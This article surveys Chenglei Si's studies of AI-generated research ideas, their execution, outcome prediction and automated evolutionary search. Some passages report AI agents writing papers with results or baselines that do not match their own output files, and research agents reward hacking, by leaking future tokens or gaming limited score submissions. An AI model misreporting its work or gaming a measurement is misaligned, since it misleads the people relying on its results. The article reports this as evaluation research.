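# Chenglei Si on automating AI research and the limits of AI scientists

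## The 2024 study of AI research ideas and the caution Si attached to it

Chenglei Si is a computer scientist who studies whether large language models (LLMs) can do scientific research. LLMs, such as Claude and GPT, are trained to predict text, and people can prompt them to write ideas and code. Since 2024, Si has repeatedly argued in papers, talks and interviews that the way to judge a machine's research idea is to carry it out and look at the result.

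Si did an undergraduate degree at the University of Maryland and began a PhD at Stanford in 2023, advised by Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto. Si works in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI concerned with human language. Si prefers to take on one or two ambitious, risky projects a year, and divides the time between LLMs and studies of people. In 2026 Si became a founding member of the company Recursive Superintelligence.

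Si laid out the programme behind this work in a spring 2025 guest lecture, *How Far Are We From Automating AI Research*. He described a pipeline with two parts. One model, the ideator, writes thousands of research ideas. A second system, the executor, turns each idea into code, runs the experiments and measures the result. Most ideas fail, and the researcher keeps the few that work. An AI scientist is a system that goes from idea to result with little or no human help. This plan can tolerate a low success rate as long as machine time is cheap, but the ideator has to produce some good ideas and the executor has to implement them correctly.

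Many groups had already built such systems, but Si complained in the lecture that "we don't know how well they work". Most of the builders had not compared their systems with humans, and had measured quality with a few raters or another LLM as judge. A well-known example is The AI Scientist, a 2024 system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that wrote whole papers and graded them with its own automatic reviewer. Si discussed it in The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, a podcast interview that Nathan Labenz recorded on 1 October 2024. Si pointed out that the papers fell short of the bar for a top conference even on the system's own scores, and that it was unclear how far to trust those scores.

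Si chose the average PhD student as a modest human standard to start with. Some forecasters were talking about automating Alec Radford, lead author of the first GPT paper, but Si called that "a pretty difficult goal."

### How the study worked

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 NLP researchers, each with at least one paper at a major AI venue. Forty-nine wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas, including 24 who did both but never reviewed their own idea. Writers had ten days and spent 5.5 hours on average. They received $300 each, with another $1,000 for each of the five best ideas.

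All the ideas concerned prompting, which means getting better results from an LLM by changing what one asks it and in what order, without retraining it. The seven topics were bias, coding, safety, multilinguality, factuality, mathematics and uncertainty. Each writer picked a topic, and the AI system then supplied an idea on the same topic. Without that matching, reviewers might have compared the choice of topics instead of the ideas.

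The AI system was simple by design, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet doing the work at each stage:

1. It searched Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, collected up to 120 papers on the topic and scored them for relevance.
2. It wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic. The prompt held ten of the papers, six worked examples and the titles of all earlier ideas, with a request not to repeat them.
3. A filter removed near-duplicates, and the model expanded what was left into full proposals.
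4. The model compared the proposals in pairs over five rounds, each time matching proposals with similar records so far, and ranked them by wins.

Reviewers then saw three sets of 49 proposals: one from the human writers, one of the AI ideas the model ranked highest, and one of the AI ideas Si judged best. Si chose the third set by hand to estimate how good the system's output could look with better ranking. Only 17 of Si's 49 choices were also among the model's.

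Writing style could have revealed which proposals came from people, since people make grammar mistakes and some write informally. So an LLM rewrote every proposal, human and AI, in one academic format, and Si checked that each human proposal had kept its content. In a small trial, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

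The 79 reviewers did not know the source of any idea. They scored each idea from 1 to 10 on novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality. Feasibility meant whether somebody could carry out the project with reasonable computing power and labour, and expected effectiveness meant whether the method would beat existing ones. The reviewers wrote 298 reviews, two to four per idea, and spent about half an hour on each.

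### What the scores support

The means below count every review once. The last column gives the outcome of three separate significance tests.

| Score (1–10) | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas picked by Si | Significant difference from human ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 | Both AI sets, in all three tests |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 | Si's picks in all three; the model's picks in two |
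| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 | None |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 | None |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 | Si's picks in two; the model's picks in none |

Several reviews of one idea are not independent, so a test that treats them as separate data points can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The second test therefore averaged the reviews and counted each idea once. As the reviews came in, Si noticed that some reviewers disliked prompting research and gave nearly everything a 2 or 3, while others gave 7s and 8s. The third test accounted for this by comparing each reviewer's average score for AI ideas with their average for human ideas. Across 70 reviewers, the AI ideas scored 0.94 points higher on novelty. All three tests also used a stricter threshold to account for the number of comparisons being made. Si and the advisers had agreed to drop any conclusion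 that failed even one test.

The difference in novelty passed every test. This moderate difference was 0.8 points on a ten-point scale, a little under half a standard deviation of the individual scores. The difference in excitement passed every test only for the set of ideas that Si had picked by hand. In the lecture a few months later, Si listed only these results as robust.

The press was less careful. In *AIs generate more novel and exciting research ideas than human experts*, New Atlas called the AI ideas "more original and exciting than the best of ours". But Si and colleagues stated in their paper that the study had not collected anybody's best ideas.

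Si added in the interview that nine of the ten ideas with the highest overall scores came from the AI. That result partly reflects the larger number of AI ideas in the study. There were 81 different AI ideas and 49 human ones, so ten ideas drawn at random would include about six from the AI.

Another weakness of the overall scores is that they correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). In their written comments, reviewers complained that AI proposals were vague about implementation, picked unsuitable datasets or left out obvious baselines. One proposal called for retraining BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. They found the human ideas better grounded and more incremental. Si, who had read all the ideas, described the AI ones as "almost weird" and saw that as part of their novelty.

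The three researchers also disclosed that Yang and Hashimoto had predicted no difference, while Si had predicted that the AI would win. Si's prediction matters somewhat for the hand-picked set, because Si chose those ideas, and much less for the set that the model ranked.

### Four thousand ideas, two hundred different ones

Generating more ideas yielded new ones only up to a point. Si and colleagues converted each idea into a numerical representation of its meaning and counted it as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea on the topic exceeded 0.8, a threshold they had set by inspecting examples. About 200 of every 4,000 ideas remained after duplicates were removed. Repeats went from a minority of the ideas in early batches to a majority in later ones, and the total number of distinct ideas levelled off.

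The returns from generating more ideas fell quickly. In a replication for *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) ran the same code with 500 ideas per topic and got 138 distinct ones. The 2024 study generated eight times as many per topic and got roughly 60 more distinct ideas.

Si was unsure what the ceiling meant. A narrow topic may contain only a limited number of ideas, or it may contain far more, of which the model can generate only a small part. Si said the second possibility would be "a huge issue". The experiment could not show which was true, because its only measure against repetition was to list the earlier titles and ask for something else. Retraining the model for variety, or sampling its output differently, might have reduced repetition further.

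Later evidence suggests that the model was at least part of the problem. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 26 LLMs propose hypotheses for puzzles taken from recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. Models that answer directly, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in Si's study, produced hypotheses very similar to one another's. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, produced more varied ones. The study compared different models on the same puzzle, whereas Si sampled a single model thousands of times, so it does not show how many distinct ideas a reasoning model would produce before levelling off. But it makes a fixed limit on the number of available ideas a less likely explanation.

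### Judges who barely agree

Someone or something also has to find the good ideas among the 200. To see whether an LLM could do this, Si and colleagues first measured how well people did. They randomly split the human reviewers into two halves, had one half pick the top and bottom quarter of the ideas, and checked how often the other half agreed, which would be 50% of the time by chance.

The human reviewers agreed with each other 56.1% of the time. On comparable measures, reviewers of finished papers agreed 66.0% of the time at the NeurIPS conference in 2021 and 71.9% at ICLR in 2024. The best LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet comparing ideas in pairs, matched the human scores 53.3% of the time. GPT-4o matched them 50.0% or 45.0% of the time, depending on the method, and the reviewer from The AI Scientist 43.3%. In the interview, Labenz mistook the 56% for the rate at which the LLM judge agreed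 with people, and nobody corrected him.

The gap between 56.1% and 53.3% is weak evidence against LLM judges by itself, because the test used a few dozen ideas and the gap amounts to about two of them. The third set of proposals is better evidence. Si's picks had higher average scores than the model's on all five measures, so the model passed over ideas that reviewers preferred.

The human figure is arguably more troubling. Experts agreed fairly well about papers but hardly at all about proposals, most likely because, as Si and colleagues wrote, proposals had no experimental results to examine. Claude also did worse on untested ideas. Given one accepted and one rejected ICLR submission, it had picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time, even after the researchers rewrote both as proposals. But people had written those submissions after doing the work. On ideas that nobody had tried, Claude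 did barely better than chance.

Si doubted that a more consistent judge would solve this, because an LLM might agree with people more often by relying on superficial features that happen to correlate with high scores. Bao and colleagues collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists and found that none of three LLM judges from 2025 correlated with the experts above 0.35 on any dimension. A smaller model that they trained on the experts' ratings did much better. In biology, it correctly predicted which of two hypotheses a scientist would call more novel 69% of the time, while peer reviewers agree with each other about 61% of the time. So a machine can learn expert taste, but these ratings don't show whether the ideas experts prefer work.

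### The critics and Si's replies

The study drew a good deal of criticism online, and Si conceded much of it.

A common objection was that prompting is a narrow and rather easy area of AI research. Si and colleagues chose it because they wanted people to carry out the same ideas later, and prompting projects are quick and need little hardware. In the interview, Si added that the same system could be applied to other subjects, such as synthetic training data or new training objectives. Neither point shows that the result holds outside prompting, and Si and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that conclusions might differ in other fields. They probably would, because the scientists whom Bao and colleagues surveyed rated AI ideas in social science as less novel, less feasible and less likely to be true than those in the other fields.

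Others said that the human ideas were not the best that experts could do. "Totally true", Si answered. Of the 49 writers, 37 had thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The comparison was also uneven because each person submitted a single idea, while the AI's entries were the winners of a tournament among a couple of hundred. For a stronger baseline, Si planned to compare AI ideas with the papers that EMNLP, a leading NLP conference, would accept in autumn 2024. In July the team had generated and stored AI ideas on 23 topics from the conference's call for papers.

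Labenz also worried that an LLM might have learned which words make an idea sound novel. Si had hoped that rewriting all the ideas in one style would remove such words, but admitted that the team "didn't really 100% rule out this possibility".

Gupta and Pruthi soon found some evidence for that worry. They asked 13 experts to assume that 50 AI-generated research documents were plagiarised and to look for the sources. The documents were 36 new proposals from Si's code, ten papers by The AI Scientist and the four AI proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples. For 24% of the documents, including two of Si's four examples, the experts found either a one-to-one match with earlier methods or heavy borrowing from them, and the researchers behind the earlier work confirmed it.

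One was *Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification*, a method for estimating how sure an LLM is of its answer. Gupta and Pruthi matched it step by step to a 2023 paper. The parts had new names, such as "resonance graph" for "weighted adjacency matrix". Si's reviewers had given it an average overall score of 6. It also seems to be an idea that Si singled out as a personal favourite in the interview, describing a method that samples many answers, maps which ones support or refute each other as a graph, and uses the graph to estimate uncertainty.

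The 24% figure should be read with caution, because experts told to look for plagiarism will tend to find it. In four cases, researchers whose work had supposedly been copied lowered the similarity score by two points or more. Gupta and Pruthi also gave their experts no human proposals to examine, so nobody knows how many of the 49 human ideas would have failed the same search. Human researchers reinvent things too. Si's reviewers did consider prior work, and 80 of their 298 reviews linked to existing papers to dispute an idea's novelty. Still, the matched example shows that expert reviewers can miss a renamed method, which makes their ratings weaker evidence that the AI ideas were in fact more novel. Si later made much the same point in a news article, *AI hypotheses lag human ones when put to the test* (2025), remarking that some reviewers "can get fooled by how exciting certain words sound"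 when the underlying idea is a known technique in new language.

Si's main reservation was that the study had not tested whether the ideas worked. In the interview, Si stood by the novelty result but questioned how much it was worth, since a novel idea can still fail. Reviewers had also scored feasibility and effectiveness, but Si said that "you are essentially asking people to predict whether this idea is gonna work", which Si considered incredibly difficult even for experts. Those scores were guesses, so the low agreement between reviewers is unsurprising, and more reviewers or better statistics would not solve the problem. Si argued that the ideas had to be carried out to find out whether they worked, and the team was already paying researchers to implement both the human and the AI ideas.

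Labenz asked what it would mean if the ranking flipped once people had carried out the ideas. Si answered that it would call into question "whether even human evaluation is reliable at the idea stage". The following June, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reported that the ranking did flip on many measures.

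## What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si and colleagues paid other researchers to carry out human and AI proposals from the 2024 study. Sixty-six people started and 43 finished, 19 with a human idea and 24 with an AI idea. Those who finished had published about 15 papers on average.

Participants said which of the seven topics they preferred, and the team gave each a random idea from one of their choices. This kept people within their expertise without letting them pick the ideas that looked best. Participants did not know whether a person or a model had written their idea. They had three months and earned $20 an hour plus $600 for finishing. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method, and the team checked every change. Projects took 103 hours on average and ended with a codebase and a paper of at least four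 pages.

Fifty-eight researchers then reviewed the projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from. They wrote 181 reviews and spent an average of 52.5 minutes on each. They saw the code as well as the paper and used nearly the same scales as the 2024 reviewers, so every idea had scores from before and after the experiments.

A third of the participants dropped out, which could have undermined the random assignment if people gave up more readily on bad ideas. Only one person left because of the idea, which was too vague to carry out, and the others left for personal reasons.

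### The AI ideas lost their lead

Each idea counts once in the table, as the average of its reviews. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference in losses at least as large as the one observed.

| Score (1–10) | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after | Extra loss for AI ideas | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 1.04 | 0.025 |
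| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 1.84 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 1.83 | 0.003 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 1.35 | 0.004 |

Before the experiments, the AI ideas rated significantly higher than the human ideas on all four scores. After the experiments, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on all four. The human ideas then had higher averages on every score, but none of these final differences was significant, with p-values between 0.175 and 0.586.

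Counting all 181 reviews separately gives a stronger result. The human ideas then score significantly higher than the AI ideas on excitement, effectiveness, overall quality and soundness (whether the work is technically correct and the experiments well designed), but still not on novelty. As in the 2024 study, though, counting this way can overstate the evidence. Si and colleagues concluded that they could not confirm their preregistered hypothesis that human and AI ideas would score differently after execution.

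The difference in how far the scores fell is easier to detect than the final gap because it is larger. On excitement, for instance, the AI ideas began 1.25 points ahead and ended 0.59 behind, a swing of 1.84. So the study gives good evidence that the AI's lead disappeared, but only weak evidence that human ideas work better.

Si and colleagues also argued that comparing each idea with itself cancels out differences in quality between ideas. That works only if scores before and after execution are correlated, and they barely were. The correlation between overall scores was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. For AI ideas, the correlation on excitement was −0.32, although with 24 ideas that could easily be chance. These correlations are the most direct evidence in the study against judging ideas before execution, because the experts' ratings of the proposals barely helped predict which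 projects would turn out well.

Neither group did well in absolute terms. Both groups' average effectiveness scores fell between 3 (mostly on par with existing methods) and 5 (mixed results). Their average overall scores correspond to rejection at a major conference.

### What reviewers could not see in a proposal

In 2024, reviewers had often written as if the method would work. One said of an AI proposal for reducing bias that, "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". After the experiments, almost all reviewers discussed the measured performance, and their scores often depended on it. One gave a low overall score to an AI idea for more empathetic responses because it did little better than prompting the model to be empathetic. Reviewers also noticed missing baselines and heavy computing requirements, which they had almost entirely overlooked in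 the proposals.

This explains why scores might fall, but not why they fell further for the AI ideas, since reviewers held the human projects to the same standard. The most likely reason is that reviewers had been too optimistic about the AI ideas in particular. They overestimated the effectiveness of the AI ideas by almost two points on average, but were about right for the human ideas (4.83 expected, 4.78 actual).

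Some AI proposals also included experiments that were too expensive to run. Six AI ideas, and no human ones, called for people to rate the outputs, and the participants replaced those ratings with automatic ones. *Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting* proposed having native speakers and cultural experts judge the model's answers, which a reviewer in 2024 thought could be a major contribution. The participant used an LLM judge instead. A later reviewer complained that without manual evaluation it was hard to tell whether the answers had improved.

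### One idea from proposal to result

The AI idea *Differential Confidence Mapping* illustrates the gap. LLMs often state too much confidence in wrong answers. The proposal was to show a model two questions, such as the capital of France and its third-largest city, and ask which one it was more confident of answering correctly. Many such comparisons would form a map of the model's confidence, which could then correct its stated confidence on new questions. Reviewers gave the proposal 6.0 for novelty, 6.0 for excitement, 5.0 for expected effectiveness and 5.3 overall.

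The participant built the method for GPT-4o and compared it with two simpler ones. The first fits a curve that converts the model's stated confidence into the probability that it is right. The second asks the same question several times and counts how often the answers agree. At its best setting, the new method matched the fitted curve on accuracy (81.4%) and on the Brier score (0.151), which measures error in probabilities. Repeated asking did slightly better on both. The new method led only on a measure of how well a system does when it can decline the questions it is least sure of. That lead depended on tuning, since a 10% change in one parameter moved the score from 0.6 to 0.8, and repeated asking scored 0.7.

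After the experiments, reviewers still found the idea original, and its novelty score rose slightly, to 6.3. But it didn't work well enough, and they scored it 2.3 for effectiveness, 3.5 for excitement and 2.3 overall.

The likely reason is that the method barely changed the stated confidence unless a question landed almost exactly on a point of the map. The participant subtracted a correction *w* = e^(−*αd*) from the stated confidence, where *d* is the distance from the new question to the nearest point on the map and *α* was about 1,000. At a distance of 0.01, the correction is e^(−10), or about 0.00005. The vagueness that reviewers had complained about in 2024 caused a practical problem here. The proposal's only guidance was to adjust the score to "the local confidence landscape", so the participant had to invent the central formula, and a better one might have improved the results.

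Reviewers could also be too pessimistic. They gave one human idea 4.0 for expected effectiveness, but it scored 7.0 after the experiments. The idea was to make a model act as if it had forgotten dangerous knowledge by passing each question through several prompted models that detect and deflect risky topics. The model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell from 70.9% to 26.3%, close to guessing, with only a small loss of general knowledge.

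### Other explanations for the drop

The participants' changes to the ideas are unlikely to account for most of the gap between the AI and human ideas. Si and colleagues counted 3.1 changes per AI idea and 2.9 per human idea, and found that all of them concerned experimental details such as datasets, models and prompt wording, though *Differential Confidence Mapping* shows that such details can't always be clearly separated from the method. Reviewers rated the two groups almost equally for faithfulness to the original idea (6.42 and 6.48) and equally for code quality. Leaving out the six AI ideas that had lost their human ratings made the AI's losses slightly larger.

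Participants who carried out AI ideas spent fewer hours on them than those who carried out human ideas (94 against 113 on average), but they reported knowing their topics somewhat better (3.4 against 2.9 out of 5).

Sample size is a more serious problem. Si and colleagues acknowledged that 43 projects are enough to detect the difference in losses but leave the results exposed to the luck and skill of individual participants. They did not discuss regression to the mean. When ratings are this noisy, unusually high scores tend to fall and unusually low ones tend to rise when the ideas are rated again, even if nothing else changes. The 24 AI ideas happened to have higher scores for expected effectiveness than the full set of AI ideas from 2024 (6.00 against about 5.5), and the 19 human ideas had lower scores than the full set of human ideas (4.83 against 5.13). Regression to the mean could therefore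 explain up to 0.8 points of the 1.83-point difference on effectiveness, but almost none of the difference on novelty, where both groups had started close to their averages.

All the ideas were still about prompting. Si and colleagues had no evidence on research that needs large-scale training or data collection, and said the findings might not carry over to it. The AI ideas all came from the 2024 system, and a newer model might produce ideas that hold up better when carried out.

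### Can anyone pick the winners in advance?

Si and colleagues wrote that their results qualified earlier claims, some prompted by their own 2024 paper, that LLMs have better ideas than experts do. They urged others to consider experimental results as well as ratings when evaluating AI ideas. The study does not support the claim that human ideas are better, either.

Executing ideas is expensive, though, and the warning would matter less if someone could predict the results without doing so. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this on pairs of competing methods from published papers. The task was to read descriptions of both methods, without any results, and say which had done better on most of the benchmarks. They used 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair included at least one idea published after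 the training cutoff of their base model, GPT-4.1.

Their system searched older papers for relevant evidence and passed it to a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained further on the outcomes of past pairs of ideas. It was right 77% of the time. GPT-4.1 without the extra training got about 52%, even with the same search, and other leading models of the time did little better. A model got credit only if it gave the same correct answer when the two ideas appeared in reverse order, so flipping a coin each time would score 25%. The models without the extra training were therefore probably somewhat better than their scores suggest.

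Human experts did badly. On 45 harder pairs from NLP, groups of five researchers voted on topics they knew, and their majority was right on 22 (48.9%). The system was right on 29 (64.4%), though with so few pairs the exact margin is uncertain. The best expert on each topic, whom Wen and colleagues could identify only afterwards, reached 27 (60.0%). Still, it is hard to trust expert forecasts about untested ideas when a vote of five specialists does no better than chance.

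The system learned from results, unlike a judge that learns what reviewers like. But published papers are an easier test than real proposals, because people describe a method more precisely once they have made it work. Wen and colleagues therefore also had the system predict whether each of 33 unpublished human and AI ideas from the execution project would beat its baseline. It was right on 21 (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. They do not report how many of the ideas beat their baselines. If most failed, always predicting failure might have scored just as well.

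Screening therefore looks useful for deciding which ideas to test first. Its 64% accuracy is better than chance, but more than a third of its choices would be wrong, and a lab that discarded every low-ranked idea would lose some good ones. It is also unclear how much time screening would save. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), cheaper models with similar training matched or beat the leading general-purpose models at predicting which idea would perform better, but the paper contains too few experiments to measure how much they would help in a real search for ideas.

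Perhaps the experts in these studies were judging ideas too far from their own work. Bao and colleagues asked scientists to rate AI hypotheses based on puzzles in the scientists' own recent papers, and to say how willing they would be to adopt each one. Their willingness depended by far the most on how likely they thought the hypothesis was to be true. This is reassuring, because the 2024 reviewers' overall scores had mostly followed excitement and novelty.

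Scientists preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, even after Bao and colleagues accounted for the quality ratings. The scientists also rated such hypotheses as more feasible and more likely to be true. Senior scientists were less willing to adopt AI ideas, although they did not rate them lower in quality. These findings support Si's warning, since a rating partly reflects who gives it and how familiar the idea looks. The support is indirect because nobody tested the hypotheses, and scientists might be right to prefer familiar ideas if those ideas are more often true.

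### A finished paper can mislead too

Judging the finished paper helps only if the paper describes what happened. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three AI agents (Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code) 13 computer science topics and had them do everything from the idea to the write-up. The agents produced 117 papers.

An automatic reviewer that read only the text gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, and human submissions to the ICLR conference 5.42 after weighting for the conference's acceptance rate. Zhang and colleagues then had all three agents review every paper with access to the code and logs. The average scores fell by 0.85 points for Claude Code's papers, 0.42 for Codex's and 0.86 for Kimi Code's. The two kinds of review also used different systems and instructions, so access to the files may not explain the whole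 drop.

The human audit is stronger evidence, because a paper's numbers can be checked directly against the output files. Zhang and colleagues found that 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's reported results or settings that did not match the files. Some papers reported baselines that the agent had never run. About half of the 117 papers relied on too little evidence, such as one small dataset or a single run. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the papers met the standard of a top conference, and that even the reviewers with access to the files had been too generous.

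This supports Si's warning and extends it from proposals to papers. A paper can be convincing even if the experiment was flawed, so it mattered that Si's reviewers could inspect the code. It also makes it harder to judge an idea by carrying it out. In 24% of the papers, the agent had departed from its own plan, for example by leaving out a baseline or never running a planned comparison. A good idea may then get a bad result because of how the agent ran the experiment.

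## Letting machines run the experiments

Si had met this problem in 2024, when the team tried to build an agent to carry out ideas automatically. The agent filled in a template: load the data, implement a baseline and the new method, define the metric, then run both. Its code ran and produced a score for each method. But Si told The Cognitive Revolution in October 2024 that for one text classification task the agent had used keyword matching as its baseline, which almost any modern method would beat. Si called this "totally unreasonable in this era". At other times the agent skipped steps of the method it was meant to test. Si and colleagues wrote in the 2024 paper that it also sometimes defined the metric wrongly, and they called its experiments "misleading".

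Code that ran therefore proved little until somebody had read it. Si still hoped that research ideas would become checkable the way code is. A model can produce many solutions to a coding problem, and a computer can test which ones pass.

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (January 2026), Si, Zitong Yang and colleagues built a system that runs hundreds of ideas in parallel. Si and Zitong Yang share first authorship, and Diyi Yang and Hashimoto are also authors. Execution grounding means using measured results, rather than opinions of a proposal, to evaluate or improve a system that generates ideas. The model results below also date from January 2026.

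### From an idea to a score

The executor has three parts: an implementer, a scheduler and a worker. The implementer prompts an LLM with the idea and the baseline code to write ten versions of the necessary edit. If an edit does not fit the existing code, the LLM receives the error log and can revise the edit up to twice. The implementer keeps the first edit that fits. The scheduler then finds free GPUs (the chips that train models). The worker runs the experiment and uploads the scores and logs, but stops if the code crashes.

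Si and colleagues chose two tasks. One was pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They took this task from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small, 124-million-parameter language model to a validation loss (error on unseen text) of 3.28 in the least time. They gave each idea the same 25 minutes of training and scored it by 1/loss. They timed only the best solution against the contest's target.

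Post-training adapts a model that has already learned from text. Here, the task is to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. Post-training often uses reinforcement learning (RL), which changes a model's weights to make outputs with higher reward more likely. The baseline is GRPO, an RL method in which the model writes several answers to each problem and learns to favour those whose reward is above the group's average. The task's score is the highest accuracy the model reaches on validation problems within a fixed training time.

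This design removes two of the three faults of 2024, because Si and colleagues supply the baseline and set the metric themselves. The third remains, because an edit can pass the implementer's check that it fits the code without doing what the idea describes.

Si and colleagues also had to guard against reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the measurement. A language model has to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. During development, several edits changed the model's attention mechanism, which draws on the surrounding text, so that later tokens leaked in. The model then had access to the tokens it was supposed to predict, and its loss fell without any real improvement. To prevent this, they froze the evaluation settings and made the final validation predict one token at a time, so that no later text was available. For post-training,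 they put the validation code in a separate file that the executor could neither access nor change.

Such safeguards close the holes a team knows about. The AI company Anthropic later reported that reward hacking persisted among research agents that had no labels on their own machines and had to send their predictions to a remote server for a score. Limiting submissions stopped the hacking only when the limit was around ten for hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and the same hacks came back.

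### How many ideas ran

Before any search, Si and colleagues had three models each write 50 ideas per task and implement them. An idea counted as completed if the experiment gave a valid result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 84% of its ideas on post-training and 90% on pre-training. Claude Opus 4.5 also completed about 90% on pre-training, while GPT-5 did significantly worse than both. Sonnet's best post-training idea already beat the baseline, with 60.4% accuracy against 48.0%.

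When GPT-5 implemented Sonnet's ideas, completion fell to 42% on post-training and 78% on pre-training. The ideas were the same, so most of GPT-5's failures on post-training had more to do with the executor than with the ideas. Failures usually came from complicated changes or missing software packages, so ambitious ideas were more likely to get no score.

Some of the ideas closely resembled papers from the previous three months, although the models couldn't search the literature. Si and colleagues took this as a sign that automated researchers could plausibly contribute at the frontier. Yet neither of their two examples did well when the system tried it. Sonnet's idea of rewarding a model for giving varied answers to the same problem scored 19.2%, far below the baseline. Opus's proposal to mix each token with its neighbours before every attention layer never ran successfully. The code may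 have been wrong, or the ideas may only help in other settings, and a score from an automated executor doesn't show which.

### Ten rounds of search

The system then used the scores to look for better ideas. In each round of evolutionary search, a model receives earlier ideas with their results and proposes variants and new ideas. Si and colleagues drew inspiration from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves code this way.

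All ideas in the first round are new. In each later round of *N* ideas, the model writes *aN*/100 variants, rounded down, where *a* is the exploitation rate in percent, and the rest are new. For the variants, it must combine the strengths of earlier ideas that beat the baseline. For the new ideas, it is given a random sample of everything tried so far and must propose something different. Pre-training used rounds of 80 ideas, and the exploitation rate started at 50%, so the second round had 40 variants and 40 new ideas. The rate then rose gradually. Post-training used rounds of 50.

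To test whether feedback helped, Si and colleagues compared three rounds of GPT-5's search on pre-training with the best of 240 ideas that GPT-5 generated without feedback. The two methods did about equally well at first, but search was clearly ahead from the second round on. So the model was using earlier results, and the gain can't be explained by more attempts alone.

Within ten rounds, search had raised post-training accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%. Sonnet found the winning recipe by the third round. GRPO normally reweights answers that an earlier version of the model produced, and it caps the size of each update. Sonnet dropped both and tuned the remaining settings. On pre-training, Opus brought the loss down from 3.255 to 3.141. On the contest's hardware, its solution reached the target loss in 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 for the baseline. (The search itself probably ran on faster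 machines, since the baseline got below 3.28 there within 25 minutes.)

Only Opus kept finding better ideas with more rounds. Sonnet and GPT-5 levelled off early, much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet had run out of distinct ideas in 2024. This matters for the plan to turn computing power into discoveries, because extra rounds are wasted on a model that has stopped improving. Despite its steady improvement, Opus reached only 61.6% on post-training, well below what Sonnet had found early on. Ten rounds are also too few to show where Opus would have stopped improving.

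### Beating a baseline and matching an expert

A baseline shows whether an idea improves on the starting point, but the improvement is less impressive when the starting point left a lot of room for it, as it did on post-training. The best student in a Stanford graduate course reached 68.8% on the same task with the same time limit. The search scored slightly higher, but both gained more than 20 points over the same starting code.

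The 0.6-point lead over the best student is too small to mean much. Every individual accuracy in the paper is a multiple of 0.2 points, which suggests a test of 500 problems, so the lead would be three problems. The search also picked its winner from 500 ideas by their scores on those same problems, which favours lucky runs. The result is better described as a tie with the best student, which is still good for a few rounds of automatic search.

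On pre-training, the search fell far short of the experts. As of December 2025, the best human entry in the speedrun took 2.1 minutes, which was 17 times faster than the baseline, while the search had made the baseline only 1.8 times faster. The comparison is a little unfair to the search, because it optimised the loss after a fixed time, while contestants optimised the time itself and could build on each other's public entries. But these differences don't explain such a large gap, and Si and colleagues said that it left significant room for better models and search methods. Progress was quick, and in June 2026 Si, posting as CLS, announced that a system at Recursive had achieved the state of the art on the speedrun.

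*PostTrainBench*, a 2026 benchmark, found a similar gap on a broader version of the other task. Agents had ten hours on one GPU to improve a base model on a given test, and could search the web and collect their own training data. The best agent averaged 27.9%, while the versions that the models' developers had released scored 51.1%. The developers presumably used far more than ten GPU-hours, so the comparison doesn't isolate research skill either. It does show that an agent can improve substantially on a baseline and still be far behind what experts have achieved.

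### Tuning or new algorithms

Si and colleagues had an LLM sort all the ideas from the search to check whether the models were only tuning hyper-parameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). Ideas that only changed existing settings counted as tuning, and ideas that needed new code counted as algorithmic. The table gives accuracy for post-training, where higher is better, and loss for pre-training, where lower is better.

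| Task and model | Algorithmic share | Best tuning idea | Best algorithmic idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training, GPT-5 | 95.0% | 50.2% | 60.0% |
| Post-training, Sonnet 4.5 | 58.9% | 69.4% | 67.4% |
| Post-training, Opus 4.5 | 96.3% | 50.4% | 61.6% |
| Pre-training, GPT-5 | 84.6% | 3.195 | 3.170 |
| Pre-training, Sonnet 4.5 | 68.7% | 3.208 | 3.208 |
| Pre-training, Opus 4.5 | 91.3% | 3.147 | 3.141 |

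Most ideas were algorithmic, and in most cases the best one was too. The exception is the overall winner on post-training, which counts as tuning because the baseline code already offered the simpler update rule as an option.

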